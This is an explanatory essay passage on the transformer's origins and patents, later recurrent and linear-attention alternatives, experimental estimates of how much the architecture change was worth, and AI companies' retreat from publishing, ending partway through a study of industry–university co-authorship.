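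All eight researchers behind the transformer eventually left Google, most of them years after the paper was published. Illia Polosukhin left in early 2017, before the paper was finished, to start his own company. Aidan Gomez, an undergraduate intern when he worked on the paper, co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019. In 2021 Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar left and started Adept, Uszkoreit founded a biotechnology company, Kaiser joined OpenAI and Shazeer co-founded Character AI. Llion Jones was the last to leave, in 2023, and co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. NVIDIA's chief executive hosted seven of the eight on stage in 2024, and the company noted that most had become founders. Shazeer returned to Google later that year.

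These departures can't explain the transformer's early spread, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, the third model in its series and much larger than the first two, a year before most of the authors left. But the authors did take with them implementation experience that wasn't in the paper. Uszkoreit has said that mechanisms like self-attention need very careful implementation by a few experienced "magicians" before they show any sign of working.

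### Why Google published, and what it patented

The authors mostly recall the deadline of 19 May 2017 for submitting to that year's main machine-learning conference. Parmar remembers the last English–French score arriving about five minutes before they sent the paper off. In *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, Shazeer explains why he joined, recalling that he told his colleagues the idea would "make life much, much better for all AI researchers". None of these recollections includes an argument over whether to publish. Senior managers took little interest, and Google's researchers normally published their work.

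Google applied for a patent before publishing the transformer. Its Canadian patent (Polosukhin and Vaswani, 2023) has a priority date of 23 May 2017, four days after the conference deadline and twenty days before the preprint. The American patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), names all eight authors as inventors. Google filed another application in the same family in January 2024. The original system has an encoder, which models like GPT lack. A separate application, *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), covers the decoder-only version.

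Google is not publicly known to have sued anyone over these patents. It reportedly obtained them for defense, since a large portfolio discourages others from suing. Google could have identified OpenAI as a possible target, because OpenAI's own paper called GPT a transformer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doubts that anyone at Google realised what the transformer paper meant when the company published it. Uszkoreit disagrees, saying that the team thought the transformer might be a big deal and that Google could have built something like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. But when Shazeer proposed, around the time of publication, that Google abandon its search index and train a huge transformer instead, even Kaiser thought the idea ridiculous.

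A company will only keep a discovery secret if it recognises the discovery's value before publishing it. Google's managers had not recognised the transformer's value when the company published it in June 2017. A lab that made a similar discovery today would know how valuable the transformer turned out to be.

### If Google had kept it secret

Facebook's group, with its convolutional translator, was the closest rival, but Salesforce was also close. In 2016 Salesforce researchers built a recurrent layer that did most of its computation in parallel, and in May 2017 they published a summariser whose decoder applied attention to the words it had already produced. Both designs still used some recurrence. In March 2017 researchers at IBM and in Montreal used self-attention to summarise a sentence, but they placed it on top of an LSTM.

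In September 2017 a group based mainly in Sydney published a sentence classifier that used attention without recurrence or convolution. The group already knew of the transformer and used its attention mechanism for comparison, so the classifier is not a clear case of independent discovery. It also did not generate text, which is a harder problem.

Google's own experience is the best evidence of how hard it was to make self-attention outperform LSTMs. Uszkoreit had begun thinking about self-attention around 2014, and several colleagues were sceptical. The team's translator soon matched the other alternatives to LSTMs but, in Uszkoreit's words, "it wasn't better" than an LSTM. Shazeer then overheard a conversation in a corridor, joined the project, and rewrote the code from scratch, and his version improved on the earlier results. A rival with the same idea might have stopped at results like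 the team's first ones.

The delay could have been anywhere from about six months to about four years, though one to two years seems most likely. It would have been short if Facebook or Salesforce had tried self-attention in the ordinary course of work. Google's team went from a design document in 2016 to a finished paper in May 2017, and a rival starting that summer would have had more published parts to build on. The delay would have been long if the first attempts had disappointed and groups had gone back to improving LSTMs. Image recognition suggests that this could have happened, since the field took 40 months to find the conditions under which the transformer outperformed existing methods, even though the design had been published.

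That estimate covers only rediscovery, and the secret could also have leaked. Polosukhin was already outside the company, Gomez was a student, and Shazeer had learned of the project by walking past. Google would also have had to choose between patenting the transformer and keeping it secret. Its application became public on 29 November 2018, eighteen months after the priority date, according to the Canadian record. An inventor can ask the American patent office not to publish an application, but only by giving up patents abroad.

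A delay to the transformer wouldn't have stopped work on language models. By April 2017, before the transformer was published, Radford and Sutskever had helped train a large LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that it had learned to track whether a review was favourable. OpenAI would probably have continued with LSTMs. How much worse its models would have been depends on how well LSTMs perform as they get larger.

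### Mamba: a recurrent network that trains in parallel

The transformer has proved hard to displace. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka remarks on how structurally similar the leading open models of 2024 and 2025 are to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most attempts to replace the transformer aim to reduce the memory and computation it needs for long texts. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token in every attention layer to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with each token, whereas a recurrent network needs only a fixed-size state.

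Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, published the best-known of the recurrent alternatives in December 2023, from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. Mamba belongs to the state-space models, which update their state with a simple linear rule. Earlier versions applied the same rule to every token, so they could not decide to keep a name and skip a filler word. Mamba lets the current token set the rule. In the simplest case it becomes

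hₜ = e^(−Δₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δₜ)) · Bₜxₜ

where the network computes both Δₜ and Bₜ from the token xₜ. If Δₜ is 0.01, the state keeps 99 per cent of its old value and takes in almost nothing. If Δₜ is 5, it keeps less than 1 per cent and the new token replaces it. Δ therefore does the work of an LSTM's input and forget gates.

Mamba's gates depend only on the current token, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on its previous output, so an LSTM must process tokens one at a time. Mamba can compute all its gate values at once, and two successive linear updates combine into a single update of the same form. A GPU can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A text of 1,024 tokens takes on the order of ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Gu and Dao also kept the large intermediate state in the GPU's fastest memory, because moving it in and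 out would have cancelled the gain in speed.

The Mamba paper reported that Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and that a Mamba model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice as big. The researchers also released the code and the trained models. Four months later, the Israeli company AI21 Labs published Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that combined Mamba layers with a few attention layers.

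Hochreiter, co-inventor of the original LSTM, returned with colleagues in May 2024 with the xLSTM. Its main new cell also drops the dependence on the previous output. It replaces the single stored number with a table, which it updates as

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

This is the fast-weight update that Schmidhuber described in 1991, with a forget gate and an input gate added. The group published a seven-billion-parameter version in 2025. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) introduces another LSTM-style design and compares it with Mamba-3 and three other linear-attention designs. Its experiments use texts of 8,000 tokens because earlier work reported that linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention only from about that length.

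### Hybrids from Chinese labs

Plain linear attention only ever adds to its table. Suppose a text gives a door's colour and then reports that someone has repainted it. If the table holds the value 3 under the key for the door and the new value is 5, a query for the door now returns 8, which is neither colour. The delta rule stores the difference between the new value and what the table would currently return:

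Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the query returns 5. In December 2024, Songlin Yang and colleagues in the United States published Gated DeltaNet, which also shrinks the whole table by a learned factor at each step, so old entries fade.

Even so, a table of fixed size can't keep every token of a long document separately. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained 72 models with different mixtures of linear and full attention. The mixture hardly affected general language modelling, but recall of specific items improved markedly with more full attention. The paper recommended three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer. Its largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the result was only suggestive for models hundreds of times bigger.

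In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next, with 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers. Marie (2026) notes in *Qwen3.5* that the model did worse than an older Qwen model less than half its size, though it had also trained on less than half as much text. In October the Chinese company MiniMax went back to full attention. According to Raschka in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, its team had found that linear attention looked fine on ordinary prompts but was less accurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

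The same month, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, published the opposite finding. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe, and the hybrid scored higher on every task they evaluated. It also needed up to 75 per cent less KV cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. It needs less cache because only about one layer in four still keeps one. The new layer, Kimi Delta Attention, refines Gated DeltaNet by learning a separate fading rate for each channel of the memory. Yang is a co-author. Moonshot released the trained models and the core code.

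Alibaba brought the three-to-one pattern into its main series in February 2026 with Qwen3.5, a larger model with 397 billion parameters. In July, Moonshot scaled its own design to 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the gain in scaling efficiency over the previous generation at about 2.5 times, but this figure combines the attention design with changes to other layers, the data and the training recipe. Kimi K3, whose design was published, came close to the best closed models of the time. It ranked fourth on the independent Artificial Analysis index with 57.1 points, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 59.9, and the next open-weight model had 51.1.

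### How far the new designs had spread by December 2026

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues 93 models released between January and late November 2026, nearly all of them open-weight. Twenty-four, about a quarter, use linear-attention or state-space layers, and all 24 also keep some attention layers. None uses the xLSTM. The catalogue is one expert's selection and counts some fine-tuned copies separately, so that share describes what developers build rather than how widely each design is used. Mamba layers remain mainly in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, whose largest model has 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers.

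Most of the remaining models keep attention in every layer and use other methods to reduce the computation or memory it needs. Some restrict most layers to a window of nearby tokens, and others select about 2,000 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. A few run the text through the same layers more than once. MiniMax's M2.5 uses full attention in all 62 layers and needs about 50 GB of cache for the longest text it accepts. Kimi K3 needs about 29 GB for a text more than five times as long, though part of that saving comes from compressing what its attention layers store.

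Moonshot's design spread about as fast as the original transformer. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage that uses three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each ordinary attention layer. The model came out less than nine months after the Kimi Linear paper and a few days before Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3. Two more Chinese developers, the makers of the Ling and GLM models, adopted the layer in August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could use it too, and outsiders might not find out.

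## Experiments on how much the change of architecture was worth

If Google had kept the transformer secret, its rivals would have gone on training LSTMs, and the secret would have been worth the extra compute they needed to keep up. Estimates range from about 7 times as much compute to more than 1,000 times as much. They differ so much mainly because some researchers assume the transformer has much the same advantage at every size, while others have measured an advantage that grows with size.

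### Inferring the gain from past models

In the best-known estimate of progress in training methods, Ho and colleagues calculated that better methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Later papers often date the figure from 2012, when the data begin. Ho and colleagues inferred it from the test results, dates, sizes and training data amounts of about 231 published models, and nobody has observed a gain of that size.

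They took the usual formula for loss and let each parameter and training token count for more as the years pass. A model with N parameters, published in year Y, has an effective size of

N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is a reference year and g is a rate of progress. Training data have a similar factor with its own rate. If a 2022 model reaches the same loss as a 2018 model with a tenth of the compute, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted the results of left-out models well. Across these versions, their halving time of roughly eight months comes out closer to seven and a half. Nine years contain 14.4 such halvings, which multiply to about 22,000.

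Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. No comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The later version of their paper gives a halving time of 2 to 22 months. Their method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, because cleaner training text makes each token count for more, just as a network that learns more from each token would.

To estimate the transformer's value, Ho and colleagues added a fixed percentage by which it lowers the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor E. From 103 transformers and 127 other models, they estimated this percentage at 5.4 per cent. Loss falls so slowly with compute that an older design would need 9.6 times as much compute to make up the difference, with a range of 4.3 to 34.5. The first version of the paper put this gain at 7.2 times. Because the percentage is the same for every model, the estimated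 gain changes little with scale, from 8.4 times at 10²² operations to 9.6 at 10²⁵. If the transformer's real advantage grew with compute, this method would tend to count that growth as progress over time, since compute also rose over the years.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a different objection, that labs don't choose their compute at random. They test their methods on small models before deciding how much to use. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes the methods' gains to the data and underestimates progress. If a lab with good methods uses less data because it is already ahead, the formula underestimates the value of data and overestimates progress.

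There is some evidence for the second kind of error. In experiments that hold the methods fixed, the exponent for data, β, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The calculation divides by this exponent, so the estimated rate of progress might be nine times too high. Compounded over nine years, a correction that large would reduce 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill doesn't go that far. Whitfill analyses only the data half of the formula and calls the ninefold figure a first pass. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset. Past results alone can't settle the question, and Whitfill recommends experiments.

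### Rebuilding the old methods

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. One of them, Neil Thompson, had also worked on the 22,000 estimate. The team trained old and new designs on the same web text and tuned each one.

The researchers began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each one, they replaced a modern part of the network with its predecessor and measured how much more compute the network then needed.

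| Part of the method | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its numbers | after each block | before each block | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Signal for word position | sine waves | rotary | 1.44 |
| Function between layers' multiplications | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| How the network rescales its numbers | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
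| Schedule for the size of adjustments | several | several | under 1.05 |

These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates suggested that a modern transformer was 3.55 times as efficient as one with 2017-style parts, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete models, it was 1.33 times as efficient. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, while the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did, so the test would overstate how much the modern engine contributes.

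Some changes were too hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: a factor of about 2 for networks that activate only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total is about 76, and the estimate of 22,000 is 290 times larger.

They then looked for the missing gains in larger runs. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and recorded the lowest loss each design reached at each amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. (The paper gives these thresholds as 3.4 and 2.5, after subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9.) If the trend is extrapolated to the compute that notable models used in 2017,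 the gap grows to about 77 times.

The gap between the modern and the 2017-style transformers, by contrast, stayed almost the same at every size. Of the architectural changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, only the move from the LSTM to the transformer had an advantage that clearly grew with size.

### Why the gain grows with scale

A small difference in how fast two methods improve is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that compute C brings the reducible loss down to aC^(−α) with the old method and bC^(−β) with the new one, where β is larger than α. Let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches an old model that used C. Then

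b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is C/C′, so

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If α/β is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a millionfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^1.2, or about 16. An advance with a gain of 5 in a small experiment would then have a gain of about 80 in a run with a million times the compute.

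A lab that owns the new method would want to know how much compute a rival using the old method would need to match its results. The same algebra, with C as the lab's own compute, gives a gain that grows as C^(β/α − 1). In the example, the exponent is 0.25, so the millionfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by about 32.

Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer, so the rival's disadvantage grows roughly as the cube root of the lab's compute. With their fitted coefficients, a = 39.7 and b = 74.9, the formula gives a gain of about 1,400 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. The paper reports 1,309, and rounding in the exponents can explain the difference.

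Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the factor of 1,309 to a change in how compute is divided between model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. The 2022 revision, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, called for increasing both equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by calculation rather than experiment, that the revision was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute, which leaves a factor of 352 for the move from the LSTM to an early transformer. All other changes contribute a factor of 2.6.

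Because gains multiply, their shares have to be measured in logarithms. Two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each contributes half of it.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else tested or estimated | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

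The first two changes depend on scale and together make up the 88 per cent that the paper stresses. The transformer's share of 72 per cent is larger than it may sound, because the other two factors multiply to less than 10.

Any figure for the pace of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same up-to-date transformer every year with a larger budget. Its methods seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the gap widens with compute, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A lab with a secret method would have to judge its lead against what its rivals use now, at the scale they can afford.

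### How far the small experiments can be trusted

By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure depends on extrapolating two straight lines by another factor of 65,000 in compute. Their slopes differ by only about 0.02. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by a quarter in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. An earlier version of their paper gave 6,930. The scale-dependent changes kept most of the logarithmic share in all these cases, so the finding that they contributed most is more reliable than the estimates of how much.

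The choice of LSTM matters too. Gundlach and colleagues used a single recurrent layer and made it wider as the model grew. The table that represents the tokens holds 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, which takes up about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. That leaves little more than a million for the recurrence, whereas the largest transformer has roughly 16 million parameters outside its token table. They also tried two layers, which did worse at every size. But a design that works best at 20 million parameters may not scale best, and Google's 2016 translator needed eight layers in its encoder alone.

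Each text in the experiments had only 128 tokens, which may have helped the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but predicted later ones less well. Longer texts would probably have widened the gap.

Speech recognition provides independent evidence that the gap grows. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured slopes of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the transformer improved faster. The ratio of the slopes, about 0.85, implies that a millionfold rise in compute multiplies the gain from switching to transformers by about 8.

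Translation results offer a check on the size of the gain in 2017. Hernandez and Brown, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that a transformer matched the 2014 LSTM translator with 61 times less compute. That is close to 77, but the 2014 system had no attention, so the comparison includes the effect of other advances. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, derived a gain of 20 to 50 from the scores in the original transformer paper, but they compared transformers with ensembles, which use the compute of several models. Against the best single models the ratio is 5 or 6, which understates the gain because the transformers also translated better.

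Sanderson and colleagues also tested later changes on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. Two of them, sparse attention and multi-query attention, reduce the computation attention needs in long texts or during use. They made training less efficient in the smaller model, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67, but the gains rose to 0.96 and 0.93 in the larger one. The second pair of figures is rough, because the larger model's reported losses with these changes are slightly better than the baseline's, which doesn't fit a gain below 1. Three other changes combined gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger, so an advance can help less in a bigger model as well as more.

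Although the plain LSTM scaled badly, heavily modified versions can scale well. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), modernised LSTMs reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute, and their advantage grew with the length of the text. If the transformer had stayed secret, rivals might eventually have caught up by improving recurrent networks instead.

The experiments also stop at methods known by 2023, so they leave out training models to reason at length. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from training after the main run. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, compared with about 3 in the older data. This estimate also comes from observed models and leaves Whitfill's problem unsolved. It measures how fast the compute needed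 to catch up falls, which may differ from how fast the leaders advance.

### Better data as the main source of recent progress

In a rival account, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) attribute much less of recent progress to architecture. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Because losses on different data aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from six years of better recipes.

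The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 developers used scrapes of the whole web and trained separate programs to select the text most likely to improve a model. Ho has since suggested, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, since better data may account for most of it. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made a similar case a year before Patel and Han, but noted that larger changes of architecture had begun to appear, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's attention design.

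Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their experiment doesn't measure the gain from moving away from LSTMs. Their results agree fairly well with the MIT results for the period after that move, when recipes improved only modestly. Most likely, one architectural change brought a very large gain, and after that data mattered more than the many small refinements.

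Patel and Han's figures have the same weakness as other estimates from small models. The two separate gains multiply to 44, but going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave a total improvement of only about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han also expect clean data to matter less in large models, which have room to learn from messy text as well. Their measure leaves out what they regard as the main value of work on models, which was to make very large runs possible without crashes, exhausted memory or impractically slow training. They add that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which they didn't test.

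If data are the main source of progress, secrecy is easier in one respect, because a company that offers a model for download reveals its architecture but can keep its method of filtering text hidden. But a secret data method helps a company only as much as it improves on the public ones. All the data behind the twelvefold gain were public, as was the work of collecting and filtering them.

### Who could recognise the next advance

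A method whose gain grows with scale may look worthless to anyone with a small budget. Suppose a new architecture has a gain of 0.9 over the transformer at 10¹⁸ operations, and the gain grows with compute C as C^0.3. A university group that tests it at 10¹⁸ operations finds it slightly worse than the transformer and drops it. A company that tries it at 10²² operations gets a gain of about 14. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods may exist, and that limits on compute would make them harder to discover as well as harder to use. The company could keep its result secret, and the university group might never learn that the architecture does better at larger scale.

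Because of the same difference in scale, researchers can also publish an idea before anyone knows its value, as happened with the transformer. A small laboratory would have had even less reason than Google to keep it secret. Large companies can read such papers, test the ideas at full scale and tell nobody which ones worked. Those results are a valuable secret, but any competitor with similar computing power can read the same papers and run the same tests.

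Inventing the transformer required very little compute by current standards. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the models in the 2017 paper, including those trained to test variations, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single H100, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2022, could do that many in about 11 hours at full speed. Barnett also examined 36 published training advances used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Nine took hardly any operations to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some had to be tested on many chips.

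By Barnett's estimate, the experiments behind Chinchilla scaling took about 10²³ operations, some 2,600 times as many as those in the transformer paper. Kaplan and colleagues had drawn the wrong conclusion about scaling in 2020, partly because their models were too small. Only a few organisations could have paid for the experiments that corrected this mistake, whereas an outsider could have invented the transformer.

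The MIT experiments suggest a way for outsiders to spot a promising method early. Gundlach and colleagues found the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers using eight V100 chips, an older NVIDIA model, and their final runs took three days. A university could compare slopes for any new architecture, even one that is still behind at small sizes. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which comparison to make. With a new idea, nobody would know whether a small difference in slope was real or would last, and Kaplan's error shows how misleading such slopes can be. Large labs therefore have an advantage in recognising these methods, but outsiders could recognise them too.

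Barnett also finds that this advantage is growing. Among advances that needed substantial compute, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical advance of this kind in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Few universities could afford that much compute, but it is only a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used for their largest models in 2025. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so the total compute was higher once failed attempts and later full-size tests are included. The count also leaves out discoveries that closed labs did not publish.

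## How much AI companies publish now

Since about 2023, the leading American AI companies have largely stopped explaining how their best models work. Their documents and their staff's statements leave little doubt about this. The change barely shows in counts of research papers, because company researchers still publish plenty on other subjects.

### From GPT-2 to the six-month embargo

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a paper on its design and results. It released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It also withheld the training text and code, but the idea and the capability were public. In August two recent graduates of Brown University trained and released their own copy of the largest version. OpenAI released the other versions in stages, ending with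 the largest in November.

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI did the reverse. Customers could pay to use the model, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described it only as a transformer-style model that learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Citing competition and safety, the company declined to give further details of the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. (Leaks later that year described a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token.)

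The report does show that OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, a result that would have interested any rival. But the chart gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers can't tell how much any of these models used. OpenAI also planned to share more details with some outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

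Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he argued that giving AI away makes no sense if it will eventually become extremely powerful, and expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

Google began restricting publication at about the same time, for more commercial reasons. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in February 2023 to hold off sharing their work, according to a Washington Post report quoted on Slashdot (2023). Fox Business reports that under the new policy, researchers could publish a finding only after Google had had the chance to use it in a product. Google's own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, and worry about this was part of the motive.

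By February 2024 the restrictions had spread. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. When Albergotti asked the head of one major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic told him that it still published all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was then the only large American company still sharing both its research and its models.

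The most detailed account of a publication policy appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review process that required several approvals before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers stopped some papers entirely. These included papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models, comparisons that made Gemini look bad, and some studies of weaknesses in other companies' systems, which might have seemed hostile.

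DeepMind's reply contradicted little of this. The company said it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily reports that the company acknowledged a change of policy, which began when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. Most of the scientists' evidence is anonymous, and some had left because of the rules, so they may have described the rules unfavourably. But the company's admission makes their main points credible.

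A six-month embargo is a mild form of secrecy. If Google had applied one to the transformer, the preprint would have come out in December 2017 instead of June. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, half a year of progress in methods is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much compute. A refusal to publish could set outsiders back much further. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

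### What the counts of papers show

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint called *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. A unicorn is a private company worth at least a billion dollars. The researchers listed all 317 AI unicorns that had existed between 1998 and 2025 and looked for publications that each had led, meaning that someone at the company was the first or last author. These positions usually go to the person who did most of the work and the person who directed it. They found 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints, according to Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*.

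More than half of the companies, 166 of them, had never led a paper. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* gives the other main results:

- The 16 most prolific companies produced 59.9 per cent of the papers and received 92 per cent of the citations.
- OpenAI alone received 39.4 per cent of the citations, followed by the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii with 26.6 per cent.
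- Only 24 companies had a paper with more than 200 citations.
- Only eight people at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500, had written five or more of the papers.
- The correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, or practically nothing.

Unicorns led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, about one in a thousand. This small share doesn't show a decline. If the 950 papers are among the 2,077 that these companies have ever led, nearly half of that total came out in 2025.

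The sample also leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, the companies that matter most for the history of the transformer, because they are not startups. DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, and only Meta and Google had more impact, according to figures reported by Sifted. Many unicorns sell products built on other people's models. If one of them has never led a paper, that may only mean it does no research.

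A second study covers companies of every size. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 preprints posted between 2021 and 2025 in the artificial-intelligence category of arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers before peer review. They gathered each author's affiliation from public databases and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the papers by type of institution. Where the affiliations were unclear, the model also used email addresses. Its labels matched a human check on 93 of 100 papers.

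| Authors' institutions | Papers, 2021 | Share | Papers, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 5,241 | 41.9% | 18,335 | 40.9% |
| Companies only | 729 | 5.8% | 2,594 | 5.8% |
| Both | 2,528 | 20.2% | 7,441 | 16.6% |
| Not identified | 4,021 | 32.1% | 16,462 | 36.7% |

Company papers grew about 3.6-fold in four years, the same rate as the category as a whole. The apparent fall in the share of joint papers is probably due to the growing number of unidentified papers. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 unidentified papers from each year by hand and found that just under 20 per cent were joint papers in 2021 and 30 per cent in 2025. If these proportions hold for all the unidentified papers, joint papers made up roughly 26 per cent of the total in 2021 and 28 per cent in 2025.

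They also asked whether companies and universities work together as much as one would expect by chance. If a fraction a of all authors are academics and a fraction c work for companies, a randomly assembled team of k people includes at least one of each with probability

P = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ − (1 − c)ᵏ + (1 − a − c)ᵏ

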